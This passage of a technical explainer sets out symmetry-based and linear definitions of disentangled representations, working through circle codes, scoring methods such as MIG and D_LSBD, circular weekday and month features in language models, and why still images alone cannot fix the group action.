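They also tested whether linearity helps with guessing a move from the codes before and after it. They trained random forests (collections of decision trees) on up to 10,000 transitions. With plenty of data but very shallow trees, the linearly disentangled code gave the best accuracy. With little data and deep trees, a disentangled code without linear action did best. With enough data and deep enough trees, every code they tried, even an entangled one, reached 100%. They describe the advantage as not very substantial and the results as preliminary, and guessing one of four moves of a disc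 is an easy task, so the experiment only modestly supports the hope that linearity makes learning easier.

### The circle code

Higgins and colleagues give an example of a linearly disentangled code for a grid world with N columns, N rows and N hues:

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

Each property becomes a complex number on its own circle. Column x sits at x/N of a full turn, so the last column is next to column 0. A step right multiplies the first number by e^(2πi/N) and doesn't change the other two. This rotates the first number by 1/N of a turn, so N steps bring it back to where it started.

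A complex number is a pair of real numbers, so the code also fits into six real dimensions:

(cos 2πx/N, sin 2πx/N, cos 2πy/N, sin 2πy/N, cos 2πc/N, sin 2πc/N).

For N = 3, columns 0, 1 and 2 have codes (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), rounded to two decimal places. The rotation R has rows (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, −0.5). The transformation (i, j, k) acts as a 6 × 6 matrix with blocks Rⁱ, Rʲ and Rᵏ on its diagonal.

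We can check this on the state (2, 0, 1), whose code begins with (−0.5, −0.87). One step right wraps the object around to column 0. Applying R to (−0.5, −0.87) gives (1, 0), the code for column 0. The blocks for row and hue are identity matrices, so the other four numbers do not change.

The six-dimensional space has three irreducible pieces over the real numbers, one plane for each property. Each plane is moved by exactly one subgroup, so the code passes the test.

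### Linear codes that stay entangled

A linear action does not make a code disentangled. Leave hue aside, and encode a position on the 3 × 3 grid as

(ωˣ⁺ʸ, ωˣ).

This code is injective, because the second number gives the column and dividing the first by the second gives ωʸ. It is also linear, since each step multiplies each number by 1 or ω. But both kinds of step multiply the first number by ω.

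The earlier code (x + c, y, c), with an ordinary sum, also had a number that depended on two properties, but slanted subspaces disentangled it. No change of basis can disentangle this one. A step right multiplies both numbers by ω, so it leaves only the zero vector unchanged. In a disentangled code, horizontal steps must leave the vertical part unchanged, so the vertical part could contain only the zero vector. The horizontal part would then be the whole space, and vertical steps, which must leave the horizontal part unchanged, could not change anything. But a step up changes the first number.

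The one-hot code fails for a similar reason. For the 3 × 3 grid, it is a list of nine numbers, one for each cell. Each step rearranges the entries, which a matrix can do. (For a single cycle, *EquiVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives the standard name for this cycling of coordinates, the *regular representation*.) Over the complex numbers, the space of these lists splits into nine lines. Each line has a label (p, q), where p and q are each 0, 1 or 2. A move of i steps right and j steps up multiplies the line's vectors by ω^(pi + qj), where i is the number of steps, not the imaginary unit. The table lists which steps change the vectors on each line.

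| | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | neither | horizontal only | horizontal only |
| q = 1 | vertical only | both | both |
| q = 2 | vertical only | both | both |

Of the nine pieces, one is trivial, four are moved by only one subgroup each, and four are moved by both subgroups, which makes the code entangled. The share moved by both grows with the grid, reaching 81 of the 100 pieces on a 10 × 10 grid.

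The one-hot code also shows that linearity alone is easy to achieve. Any finite world has a one-hot code, and any group acts on it through matrices, though the code needs one dimension for every state.

Discarding the four mixed pieces makes the code linearly disentangled. Adding up the entries in each column of the grid gives a one-hot list for the column, and adding up each row gives one for the row. The new code consists of these two lists, which contain six numbers instead of nine and still identify the cell.

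However, a weighted sum can compute fewer functions of the position from the two lists than from the full one-hot code. From the one-hot code, it can compute any numerical function of the position, such as a score that is 1 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. It cannot compute that score from the two lists, because it can only add a number that depends on the column to a number that depends on the row. A task that depends on combinations of properties may therefore be easier for a simple learner with the entangled code.

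### How many dimensions a cycle needs

The circle code uses two real numbers for each property, although one would be enough to identify a column. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tried to prove that the extra number is unavoidable. Their theorem states that, for their disc on a plane with wrapping edges, every linearly disentangled code with two real dimensions is constant.

Their proof gives each axis one of the two dimensions. The only linear operation on a single real number is multiplication by some number a. If N steps take the disc once round the world, 2N steps must leave the code unchanged, so a²ᴺ = 1 unless the code is constant. They conclude that a = 1, so the steps never change the code.

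This leaves out the case a = −1. If N is even, the code ((−1)ˣ, (−1)ʸ) is a counterexample. A step right flips the sign of the first number, a step up flips the sign of the second, and a full lap in either direction restores the original signs. The code is linear, disentangled and not constant. The exception seems to cover the paper's own experiment, since the learned matrices turn the code by about 60° per step, so a full lap takes six steps.

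If one axis may take both dimensions, the code (cos 2πx/N, sin 2πx/N) is another exception. It represents the column as a point on a circle and omits the row. It still meets the conditions, with a zero-dimensional vertical part.

Neither exception is a good code when N ≥ 3, because each gives many positions the same code. The correct version of the theorem is therefore that, for N ≥ 3, no injective linear code for this world fits into two real dimensions, even if the code is entangled. In suitable coordinates, a finite group of 2 × 2 real matrices contains only rotations and reflections. If its members all commute, then either repeating one of them produces all the others, or the group has just four members. The N² moves of this world fit neither description when N ≥ 3. When N = 2, there are four moves, and ((−1)ˣ, (−1)ʸ) gives all four positions different codes.

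We can also find the minimum number of dimensions for a disentangled code. If the code is injective, the Nth power of the matrix for "one step right" must be the identity, and no lower positive power can be. A single real number cannot do this for N ≥ 3, because the only real numbers with a positive power equal to 1 are 1 and −1, which repeat after at most two steps. Each axis therefore needs at least two real dimensions, and the circle code shows that two are enough. Two cyclic axes need four dimensions, and the grid world with hue needs six. The linear definition thus conflicts with scores that penalise a code for spreading one factor over several numbers.

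### What a trained model did with the cycle

Higgins and colleagues trained a network called CCI-VAE on a grid world. It learned a straight axis for each property instead of a circle, so it did not preserve the cyclic structure of the changes. It did preserve the fact that the changes commute, since the plotted codes for the positions formed an approximately regular grid, on which "right, then up" led to nearly the same place as adding the two separate shifts.

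Adding a constant for each step is not linear, because it moves the zero vector. Appending a fixed 1 to the code solves this, because a matrix can then add a constant by adding a multiple of that 1. The lost cycle is a more serious problem, because a step from the last column must jump back across the line while every other step moves a short distance forward. No matrix can do both when there are three or more columns.

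CCI-VAE did not learn the circle code even when it had enough dimensions to do so. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave it the four dimensions that the circle code needs for their disc world, but it used only two, for the horizontal and vertical positions. They then kept this straight code and trained a separate network to predict how each move would change it. The network learned the jump at the edge, so the code and the learned rule together approximated a disentangled representation, though not a linear one. Their own model, Forward-VAE, learned the circle code, but they trained it on transitions and built the two blocks into its matrices.

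### Weekdays and months in language models

Language models provide a test on codes that nobody designed to be circular. A language model computes a vector for each word at each of its layers. Researchers call these vectors activations, and they serve as the model's codes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activations for the seven days lie in calendar order round a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do those for the twelve months. (They call such a feature "irreducible", but in a statistical sense: no rotation of it yields two parts that are independent or that never occur together.)

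They also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is", replaced Monday's point on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average. The answers shifted towards the correct ones for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

A circle of seven points is still weak evidence for the first two conditions. An activation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and seven vectors in so large a space will normally be linearly independent. If they are, some matrix maps each day's vector to the next day's, and Sunday's back to Monday's, however the days are arranged, just as for a one-hot code. The circle shows, in addition, that a rotation in a plane approximately performs this mapping. We still need to explain why the arrangement is so regular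 and find out whether the same matrix works in every sentence.

The regularity seems to come from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that simple word-embedding models trained on such statistics give the months pairs of sine and cosine coordinates, and each pair traces a circle. They found the same pattern in large language models. In word vectors of moderate size, the pattern remained even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because the use of many other words also depends on the time of year.

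Storan and colleagues extended the proof to other groups. If the statistics of a family of words stay the same under a group, the word vectors are made of that group's irreducible pieces. The months, for example, occupy more than one circle. In word vectors from a Wikipedia text, a step of one month corresponded to a turn of about 31° in one plane and 66° in another, where perfect symmetry would give 30° and 60°. The researchers also studied the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. The symmetries there are transposition and inversion, which do not commute. A two-dimensional irreducible piece predicted the arrangement of the chord vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

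Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, proved a similar result for a simplified model of next-word training. If the correct predictions for the seven days are shifted copies of one another, the inner product of two days' vectors depends only on how many days apart they are. They found approximately this pattern in open language models. The pattern implies a linear action, because moving every day on by one preserves all lengths and angles, and any such map extends to a rotation or reflection of the space the vectors span. This establishes the first two conditions for the seven vectors. The third holds trivially because there is only one subgroup.

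A harder test is whether one matrix works across sentences. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) reports fitting operators for moves of one, two and three days to the activations of two small models, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, with random sentences before the day. Applying two operators in either order gave almost the same result, with a discrepancy of at most 3% of the energy of the move at every layer. Operators must commute to form an action of the seven-day group, but steps along a straight line also commute, so this result does not show that seven one-day moves return to the starting day. A simpler edit, which moved the activation from the average for the current day to the average for the target day, did nearly as well on the sentences used for fitting. That edit depends on which day is current, so it is closer to a lookup table than to a single matrix.

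*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) studied how context affects weekday activations in Llama-3.1-8B. It took thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the excerpt mostly shifted the seven weekday points together, and sometimes rescaled them, but hardly rotated them. The points for a single day scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius before correcting for this shift, and by 0.23 after. So changing the day moves the activation by roughly the same vector in most contexts, as it should if day and context have separate subspaces. But a rotation about a fixed centre would send a shifted circle to the wrong place. One matrix can work for all contexts only if the shifts lie in directions independent of the weekday plane, so that the matrix can leave them unchanged.

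The same researchers came closest to testing the third condition, using sentences that gave both a clock time and a day. They found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. They then pushed the activation for a weekday towards a neighbouring day and asked the model to predict an hour. The push barely changed the predicted hour (by less than 0.02 hours), whereas an equally strong push in the "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours. However, they pushed only up to halfway to the next day, and half a step does not belong to the seven-day group. The clock times also varied mainly along a single line, which gives no evidence of a cyclic action for hours.

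The points between the days matter if we want the group to include all rotations of the circle, not only the seven that take days to days. Engels and colleagues had suggested that these points are meaningful, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the point by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and that irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced similar shifts. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported that moving an activation along a fitted curve changes the model's behaviour in step. Gupta and colleagues saw such smooth changes only when they intervened near the output. After interventions in an early layer, behaviour stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly in between. This fits a group with seven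 members, where the rest of the circle is unused, and is evidence against a continuous group of rotations.

A model may represent months on a circle without calculating by rotating it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary addition, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output 14. The month circle was present at the word "August", but at the position where the model combines the two inputs, it appeared only several layers after the addition.

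This is consistent with the definition, which concerns the codes for August and February, not how a model gets from one to the other. But the main reason for wanting linearity was to keep the transition model simple. Llama-3.1-8B has a code on which "six months later" could be a half turn, yet it computes the answer to this question another way.

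## How does the definition compare with older ones, and how is it scored?

The circle code uses two numbers for each cyclic property. Many older measures of disentanglement penalize this because they allow only one number for each factor. Higgins and colleagues compared their definition with three criteria researchers were already using to see where it differed.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

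A code is *modular* if each latent (each number in the code) depends on at most one factor. It is *compact* if each factor affects only one latent. It is *explicit* if a linear function of the code can recover the value of every factor. Ridgeway and Mozer introduced these names in 2018. The same year, Eastwood and Williams called similar properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and their score is known as DCI.

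The symmetry definition keeps modularity but replaces "factor" with "subgroup" and "latent" with "part of the code". This can change whether a code counts as disentangled. Suppose a graphics program sets a solid object's orientation by three angles, one for each axis, and a code stores each angle in its own latent. The code is perfectly modular by the older criterion. But rotations about different axes do not commute, so they do not form a direct product, and the symmetry definition puts all three angles in a single part. The older criterion suits someone who only wants to read off the program's settings. However, the angles partly reflect a convention, because the same orientation has different angles if the program applies the three rotations in another order.

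The definition does not require compactness, since it allows parts of any dimension. Most methods and scores of the time assumed compactness, but some, including Ridgeway and Mozer's own score, allowed a factor to occupy several latents.

One of the two requirements of explicitness is that the code contains information about every factor. Higgins and colleagues agree, although their three conditions do not enforce this, and they add that what counts as a factor depends on the decomposition. For example, suppose two numbers in a code for the grid world each mix column with row, while a third records hue. The code is entangled with respect to columns, rows and hues, but disentangled with respect to position and hue. The mixing does no harm in a task that never needs the column on its own.

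The other requirement is that a linear function can read the factors from the code. Higgins and colleagues do not require this in their basic definition or in their linear version, which concerns how transformations act on the code, not how it is decoded. On a grid with four columns, the circle code places columns 0, 1, 2 and 3 at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Columns 0 and 2 are opposite each other, as are columns 1 and 3, so any linear function, even with a constant added, has the same average over both pairs. The column numbers average 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so no such function returns the column number. The plain code (x, y, c) makes the column number easy to read, but no single matrix can move each column to the next and the last back to the first.

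### What the definitions have in common

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, compared the definitions using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by the maps between them. They argue that the shared core is the idea of a product. If m is the map from factors to codes, modularity means that m is a product of separate maps:

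m(y₁, …, yₙ) = (m₁(y₁), …, mₙ(yₙ)).

They obtain the symmetry definition by replacing sets with sets on which a group acts, and ordinary maps with equivariant ones. The same product structure then requires each subgroup to act on its own part of the code. They conclude that the two approaches are essentially the same in this respect. However, they assume that the factors themselves form a product, while Higgins and colleagues assume only that the group does.

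Zhang and Sugiyama also weaken explicitness, requiring only that some function, linear or not, recover the factors from the code. Four examples show how a representation can have some of the properties without the others.

- A constant code is modular but not explicit.
- Rotating the axes of a good code leaves it explicit, but usually not modular.
- If every part of the code holds a full copy of all the factors, each factor can be recovered from its own part, but the code is not modular.
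- If the first part stores the column twice and the second stores the row once, the code is modular and explicit. But a first part such as (0, 1) corresponds to no column, which is a problem for anyone who wants to generate pictures by varying the code.

If a code is modular and explicit, each factor can be recovered from its own part alone. Suppose two columns had the same first part, which is the part that encodes the column. By modularity, the other parts do not depend on the column, so two states that differed only in column would have the same code. No function could then recover the column from the code, which contradicts explicitness.

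Zhang and Sugiyama conclude that modularity and explicitness together should define disentanglement. The 2018 definition has a counterpart of modularity but none of explicitness, so the constant encoder passes. Their weaker repair requires different transformations to act differently on the codes, and their stronger one requires the code to determine the state. The weaker repair excludes the constant encoder but still lets a code omit facts that the group never changes. If the object in the grid world can be a cup or a pyramid, a code that records position and hue but omits shape still passes, because all 27 transformations act on it differently.

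### Statistical independence

Another tradition holds that the parts of a disentangled code should be statistically independent across the data, so that knowing one part does not help to predict another. A common measure of dependence is *total correlation*, which compares the joint distribution of the latents with the distribution they would have if they were independent. A practical advantage of this approach is that it can be applied to a collection of pictures without any record of actions.

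The symmetry-based definition can give a different result from one that requires statistically independent parts when the factors are correlated. Suppose a world has two columns and two hues, each numbered 0 and 1. The columns are equally common, and in each column the hue number matches the column number in 80% of the pictures. The code (x, c), which gives the column and hue, is disentangled with respect to steps and hue changes, but its parts are correlated.

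A second code replaces c with a number s that is 0 when x and c match and 1 when they differ. In either column, s is 0 in 80% of the pictures, so x and s are independent. The new code loses no information, but a step right changes both numbers. A learner trained to find independent latents would therefore choose (x, s), even though it is entangled with respect to steps and hue changes. If column and hue were independent and both hues were equally common, the parts of both codes would be independent, and the statistics would give no reason to choose one code over the other. This is a small example of the ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues proved for continuous factors.

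Independence also depends on how the pictures are collected. If the hue matched in 80% of the pictures for one column and 50% for the other, the parts of (x, s) would no longer be independent, even though the encoder and the effect of each step would not change. Zhang and Sugiyama identify a related weakness in scores that use the mutual information between factors and codes (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). These scores rely on a fixed distribution of factors, but the distribution can change between training and use.

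The symmetry definition does not depend on these frequencies, but it requires a decomposition of the symmetry group into subgroups. The code (x, s) is disentangled with respect to a different pair of subgroups, one that changes column and hue together and one that changes hue alone.

### Causal factors

In *causal representation learning*, researchers look for latents that correspond to the causal factors behind the data, and for the relations between those factors. According to Dang-Nhu and colleagues, researchers have proved that such factors can be recovered under various assumptions, for example about which interventions are available or how many factors influence one another. Causal methods can learn from actions, as the symmetry approach can, but Dang-Nhu and colleagues left them out of their experiments because they consider the assumptions too different.

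The difference matters when one factor influences another. Suppose a cup stands on a table with wheels. Pushing the table moves both, while pushing the cup moves only the cup. A causal representation can store the table's position t and the cup's position p in the room, and record that t influences p. An intervention on the table should then change both numbers.

Under the symmetry definition, if each number is a part, the code (t, p) fails because pushing the table changes both numbers. The code (t, p − t) passes because its second number records where the cup stands on the table. If the parts can be slanted subspaces, (t, p) also passes, because pushing the table shifts the code along the direction (1, 1) and pushing the cup shifts it along (0, 1). So the disagreement in this example is only about coordinates. However, the symmetry definition does not separately represent the one-way dependence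 of the cup's position on the table's, which is explicit in a causal model.

### Turning a definition into a score

A trained network rarely meets any of these definitions exactly, so researchers need to measure how close it comes. *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives a general method for converting a logical definition into a score, where 0 means the network meets the definition exactly.

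| In the definition | In the score |
|---|---|
| two things are equal | the distance between them |
| A and B | the sum of their scores |
| A or B | the smaller of their scores |
| for every | an aggregate, such as the maximum or mean |
| there exists | the smallest value achievable |
| if A, then B | B's score minus A's score, or 0 if this is negative |

For modularity, the definition requires that separate maps m₁ and m₂ *exist* and that the code *equals* (m₁(y₁), m₂(y₂)) for *every* choice of factors. The score is therefore the distance from the code to the nearest modular one. Zhang and Sugiyama illustrate this with two factors that can each be 0 or 1, and the code

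(0, 0) ↦ (1, 2), (0, 1) ↦ (3, 4), (1, 0) ↦ (5, 6), (1, 1) ↦ (7, 8).

The first number should depend only on the first factor. When that factor is 0, the number is 1 or 3, so the best single value is 2. When it is 1, the best value is 6. Likewise, the best values for the second number are 4 and 6. The mean squared error is 1 for the first number and 4 for the second, for a total of 5.

Zhang and Sugiyama prove that a score of 0 guarantees the property. The property also guarantees a score of 0, as long as its definition contains no "if … then". One definition of explicitness, "if two codes are equal, then their factors are equal", does contain one. The resulting score measures how much the code squeezes different factor values together, so it penalises the code 0.01y even though that code loses no information.

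They then tested their scores and several older ones on ten artificial codes with known faults, rescaling their own so that 1 was perfect. The constant code, which is modular but uninformative, scored 1.00 on all five of their modularity measures and at most 0.90 on their informativeness measures. The older Mutual Information Gap (MIG) gave its top score of 1.00 to three codes that were informative but not modular by their definition. Some of this disagreement may arise because they require the first part of a code to encode the first factor, the second part the second factor, and so on, while MIG accepts any matching.

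### D_LSBD: undo the transformation and measure the spread

Tonnaer and colleagues designed a score, D_LSBD, specifically for the linear symmetry definition. LSBD stands for "linear symmetry-based disentanglement". The score requires a data set in which every picture xₙ comes from applying a known transformation gₙ to one base picture x₀, so that xₙ = gₙ·x₀. The calculation has three steps.

1. Choose a linearly disentangled matrix representation ρ, and use it to undo each transformation in the space of codes. This turns the code h(xₙ) into ρ(gₙ)⁻¹h(xₙ). If the encoder is equivariant under ρ, every result equals h(x₀).
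2. Measure how far the results are from one another, using their average squared distance from their mean.
3. Repeat this for every linearly disentangled ρ, and keep the smallest spread.

The score is 0 for a linearly disentangled code, and larger values are worse. The formula rescales each part of the code so that its average squared length is 1. Otherwise, a model could improve its score just by shrinking its codes.

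Nobody can try every matrix representation, so Tonnaer and colleagues implemented the score for groups made of rotations in a plane, handling one subgroup at a time. From each code, they subtract the average over that subgroup's transformations. If the code is disentangled, this removes what the other subgroups contribute. They keep the two directions in which the remaining codes vary most. Then they try rotations by ω times the known angle, for whole numbers ω in a range such as −10 to 10, and keep the best. This gives an upper bound on the true score.

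For example, if four columns wrap round, the circle code places them at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a step right is a quarter turn. Turning the four points back by 0, 1, 2 and 3 quarter turns, respectively, takes them all to (1, 0). The points then have no spread, so the score is 0.

A flawed code might place the columns at equal distances along a straight line, at (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0). Turning these back by 0, 1, 2 and 3 quarter turns gives (−3, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, 3). Their mean is (−1, 1), and their squared distances from it are 5, 1, 1 and 5, with an average of 3. The original points have an average squared length of 5, so the rescaled spread is 3/5 = 0.6. Half turns would give 0.8 and no turning would give 1, so quarter turns are the best choice and the score is 0.6.

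A constant code also scores 0, because identical codes have no spread under the trivial matrix representation. The score, like the three original conditions, therefore needs a separate check that the code retains information.

### How existing models scored

Tonnaer and colleagues used five sets of images. *Square* shows a white square in 64 horizontal and 64 vertical positions, with edges that wrap round. *Arrow* shows an arrow in 64 hues and 64 orientations, and *Airplane* shows a three-dimensional model of an aeroplane in 64 colours and 64 headings. Each of these three sets has 4,096 pictures and two subgroups. The fourth set shows 626 different model aeroplanes from *ModelNet40*, and the fifth uses photographs from *COIL-100* of 100 objects on a turntable. Both have only one subgroup, rotation about a vertical axis.

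They trained six standard variational autoencoders (VAEs) like CCI-VAE, which learn from pictures alone. They also tested a method by Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020) designed to meet the symmetry definition, and their own LSBD-VAE, which learns partly from known transformations. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the six standard models shown as a range from best to worst.

| Data set | Six standard models | Quessard and colleagues | LSBD-VAE, fully labelled |
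|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.63–1.91 | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Arrow | 1.01–1.62 | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| Airplane | 1.29–1.48 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| ModelNet40 | 0.28–0.42 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| COIL-100 | 0.41–0.58 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The first three rows are not comparable with the last two. After rescaling, each subgroup contributes at most 1, and the general formula adds these contributions, so two subgroups can score up to 2. The description of the practical method mentions an average over subgroups, but scores as high as 1.91 fit a sum. A code with a straight line of 64 positions for each of two properties would score about 1.39.

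None of the standard models scored close to 0 on any data set. LSBD-VAE did much better, but the comparison is uneven, as Tonnaer and colleagues acknowledge. They gave LSBD-VAE the group and a suitable matrix representation in advance, and trained it to reduce a simplified version of the score itself. The result shows that a network can reach low scores on these images with this help. They also tried Forward-VAE, the model by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues. It scored 0.012 on the disc world it was designed for, but Tonnaer's group could not get reasonable results from it on their own data.

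A total score alone may not show which part of a representation failed. On Arrow, Quessard and colleagues' method clearly learned the rotations and linearly disentangled them, but it failed to learn colour and its total score was poor.

The older scores often disagreed with D_LSBD. On Arrow, the plain VAE scored 0.96 out of 1 for modularity but a poor 1.32 on D_LSBD. It seems to have kept hue and orientation in separate latents without arranging either in a regular circle. Tonnaer and colleagues found that codes with good D_LSBD scores also did well on many older measures, but there were exceptions. On COIL-100, LSBD-VAE scored 0.80 for modularity, while all six standard models scored at least 0.98.

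### The Independence score

*Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (Painter, Prugel-Bennett and Hare, 2020) proposed an earlier score, the Independence score, which tests a narrower property. It measures whether different subgroups move the code in independent subspaces, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. In the paper's comparison, Forward-VAE averaged 0.93, while six standard models ranged from 0.29 to 0.81.

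Tonnaer and colleagues object that Independence covers only one aspect of the linear definition, the separation of the subgroups. In the straight-line code, for example, horizontal steps move the code along one axis and vertical steps along another, so the two subgroups act in independent subspaces. But no matrix can represent a step right on this code, so the action isn't linear. D_LSBD tests for both separation and linearity.

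Independence ranked the models that Painter and colleagues trained on the disc world much as the modularity score and DCI did, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.86. It agreed only weakly with MIG (0.18) and SAP (0.29). Forward-VAE scored 0.99 on Independence in this test but only 0.02 on MIG.

### Why MIG and SAP penalise the circle code

MIG and SAP (Separated Attribute Predictability) both give higher scores to codes that store each factor in a single latent. For each factor, MIG measures how much information each latent carries about it, subtracts the second-highest amount from the highest, and divides by the total information in the factor. The final score is the average over factors. SAP is similar but uses how accurately each latent predicts the factor.

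We can calculate MIG for a grid with four columns and four rows. A column number that is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 contains 2 bits of information. In the straight-line code, one latent carries all 2 bits and the others carry none, so the gap is 2 and MIG is 2/2 = 1. In the circle code, the first latent is 1, 0, −1 or 0 for the four columns. It cannot distinguish column 1 from column 3, so it carries 1.5 bits. The second latent is 0, 1, 0 or −1, and it also carries 1.5 bits. The gap is 0. MIG and D_LSBD therefore rank these codes in opposite orders:

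| Code for each axis | MIG (1 is best) | D_LSBD for each axis (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| straight line | 1 | 0.6 |
| circle | 0 | 0 |

Dang-Nhu and colleagues scored several methods on a moving coloured disc, rows of rotating objects, and rendered three-dimensional scenes. Their own method was nearly perfect on the β-VAE, Independence, modularity and DCI scores. But every method did poorly on MIG and SAP, because a linear code needs at least two real dimensions to represent a cycle of three or more steps.

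The one exception supports this explanation. In a world with two objects that can swap places, one subgroup has only two members, and a single number that changes sign can represent it. MIG and SAP did not penalise that part of the code in the same way. In another test, with a robot arm, adding noise to the actions raised the SAP score. Dang-Nhu and colleagues had expected this, since a good linear code for rotations must have a low SAP score.

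But a low MIG or SAP does not show that a code is good. On Square, Tonnaer and colleagues measured similarly low MIGs for the fully labelled LSBD-VAE (0.03) and the plain VAE (0.01), although their D_LSBD scores were 0.00 and 0.63. One remedy would be to calculate the information for whole parts of the code instead of single latents. In the circle code, the pair of numbers for the column carries all 2 bits about the column and the pair for the row carries none, so MIG would rise from 0 to 1. But this works only if we already know which latents belong together.

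## Can such a representation be learned from still images?

To compute D_LSBD, we need to know which transformation produced each picture. Most image collections are unordered and don't record this. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that such pictures can't be enough, and that a learner also needs transitions, each consisting of an observation, the action taken and the observation that followed.

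### Two worlds with the same pictures

Their example is an object whose colour runs through a cycle. In one world, "advance the hue" takes red to green, green to blue, and blue back to red. In another, it takes red to blue, blue to green, and green back to red. Both worlds have the same states, the same three-element group and the same pictures, and differ only in how the group acts on the states. Photographs of red, green and blue objects could therefore come from either world. A single transition, such as a red picture followed by the action "advance" and then a green picture, is enough to identify the world.

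The general theorem works the same way. Suppose an encoder and a rule for transforming its codes meet the first two conditions in one world. A rival world has the same states and group but a different action, so some transformation g takes some state w to a different state in each world. Both worlds can produce the same training set of stills. But the rule predicts only one new code for w under g, so if the encoder gives the two resulting states different codes, the prediction is wrong in the rival world.

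The proof assumes that the two destinations have different codes. A constant encoder is an exception because it meets the conditions in every world, but it is useless.

The theorem also gives a minimum number of rival worlds, which is too high for the hue example. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues count all 3! = 6 orderings of the three colours, which would leave five rivals. But red–green–blue, green–blue–red and blue–red–green are the same cycle with different starting points. N colours allow (N − 1)! cycles, so three colours allow only two, which leaves one rival. The argument still holds because one rival is enough.

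### What the stills leave open

The theorem concerns an encoder together with a rule for transforming codes. When the pair fails in a rival world, only the rule may be wrong. If the encoder is injective, every rival world has its own correct rule, because each code corresponds to exactly one state. For example, suppose the encoder assigns red, green and blue the codes 0, 1 and 2 in both worlds. "Advance the hue" then adds 1 modulo 3 in the first world and subtracts 1 modulo 3 in the rival.

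For the basic definition, the still images here leave only the action to be learned. An agent could learn its encoder from still images and work out the action later from a few transitions. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues did roughly this for their disc world, using CCI-VAE's straight code.

For linear codes, the encoder itself can be wrong. Suppose the circle code places four hues, numbered 0 to 3, at 1, i, −1 and −i. If the hues advance in the order 0→1→2→3→0, each step multiplies the code by i. In a rival world with the order 0→2→1→3→0, a matrix for the step must send 1 to −1, so by linearity it must also send −1 to 1. But the step takes hue 2, whose code is −1, to hue 1, whose code is i, so no matrix can represent it. Of the six possible cycles of four hues, only the original and its reverse act linearly on this code. Three hues are too few to show the problem, because their codes form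 an equilateral triangle and both cycles are rotations of it.

A longer code avoids this failure. If each property has its own one-hot vector, a matrix can reorder the property's values by rearranging the vector's entries. This code is linearly disentangled whatever order the values come in, but it uses N numbers for a property with N values, while the circle code uses two.

The rivals so far only reorder the values of one property. A rival can also mix properties, and then even the basic definition may require a different encoder. Suppose a world has two columns and two hues, and "step right" changes only the column. In the rival world, "step right" changes both the column and the hue. "Advance the hue" changes only the hue in both worlds. The two worlds have the same four pictures, and the two transformations commute in each. But the code (x, c), for column and hue, is disentangled in the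 first world and entangled in the second, even if its parts may be subspaces that don't line up with the coordinate axes.

Real pictures contain hints about the action, since a small movement usually changes few pixels. Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, tested how much still-image models depend on these hints. They used a ball on a 10 × 10 grid with wrapping edges. CCI-VAE, trained on ordinary pictures, again learned the grid without the wrapping. The researchers then replaced each picture with a one-hot vector of the ball's position, so that every pair of different positions looked equally dissimilar. With these inputs, neither CCI-VAE nor a VAE with codes on a sphere learned any structure. A model trained on sequences of actions still learned that the positions form a torus, the doughnut-shaped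 surface made by joining opposite edges of a square.

### Forward-VAE

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built Forward-VAE to learn a linear code and the action on it together. It encodes each picture of the disc world as four numbers, and it has a 4 × 4 matrix A(a) for each of the four moves a. If zₜ is the code for the picture at time t, and aₜ is the move made then, the loss to minimise is

L = L_reconstruction + γₜ L_KL + ‖A(aₜ)zₜ − zₜ₊₁‖².

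The first term measures how badly a decoder rebuilds the picture from its code. The second is the usual VAE penalty, weighted by γₜ, which pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution. This weight shrinks during training. The third term measures the difference between the predicted next code and the actual one. A constant encoder with identity matrices would reduce the third term to zero, but the first term would be large because the decoder can't rebuild different pictures from the same code.

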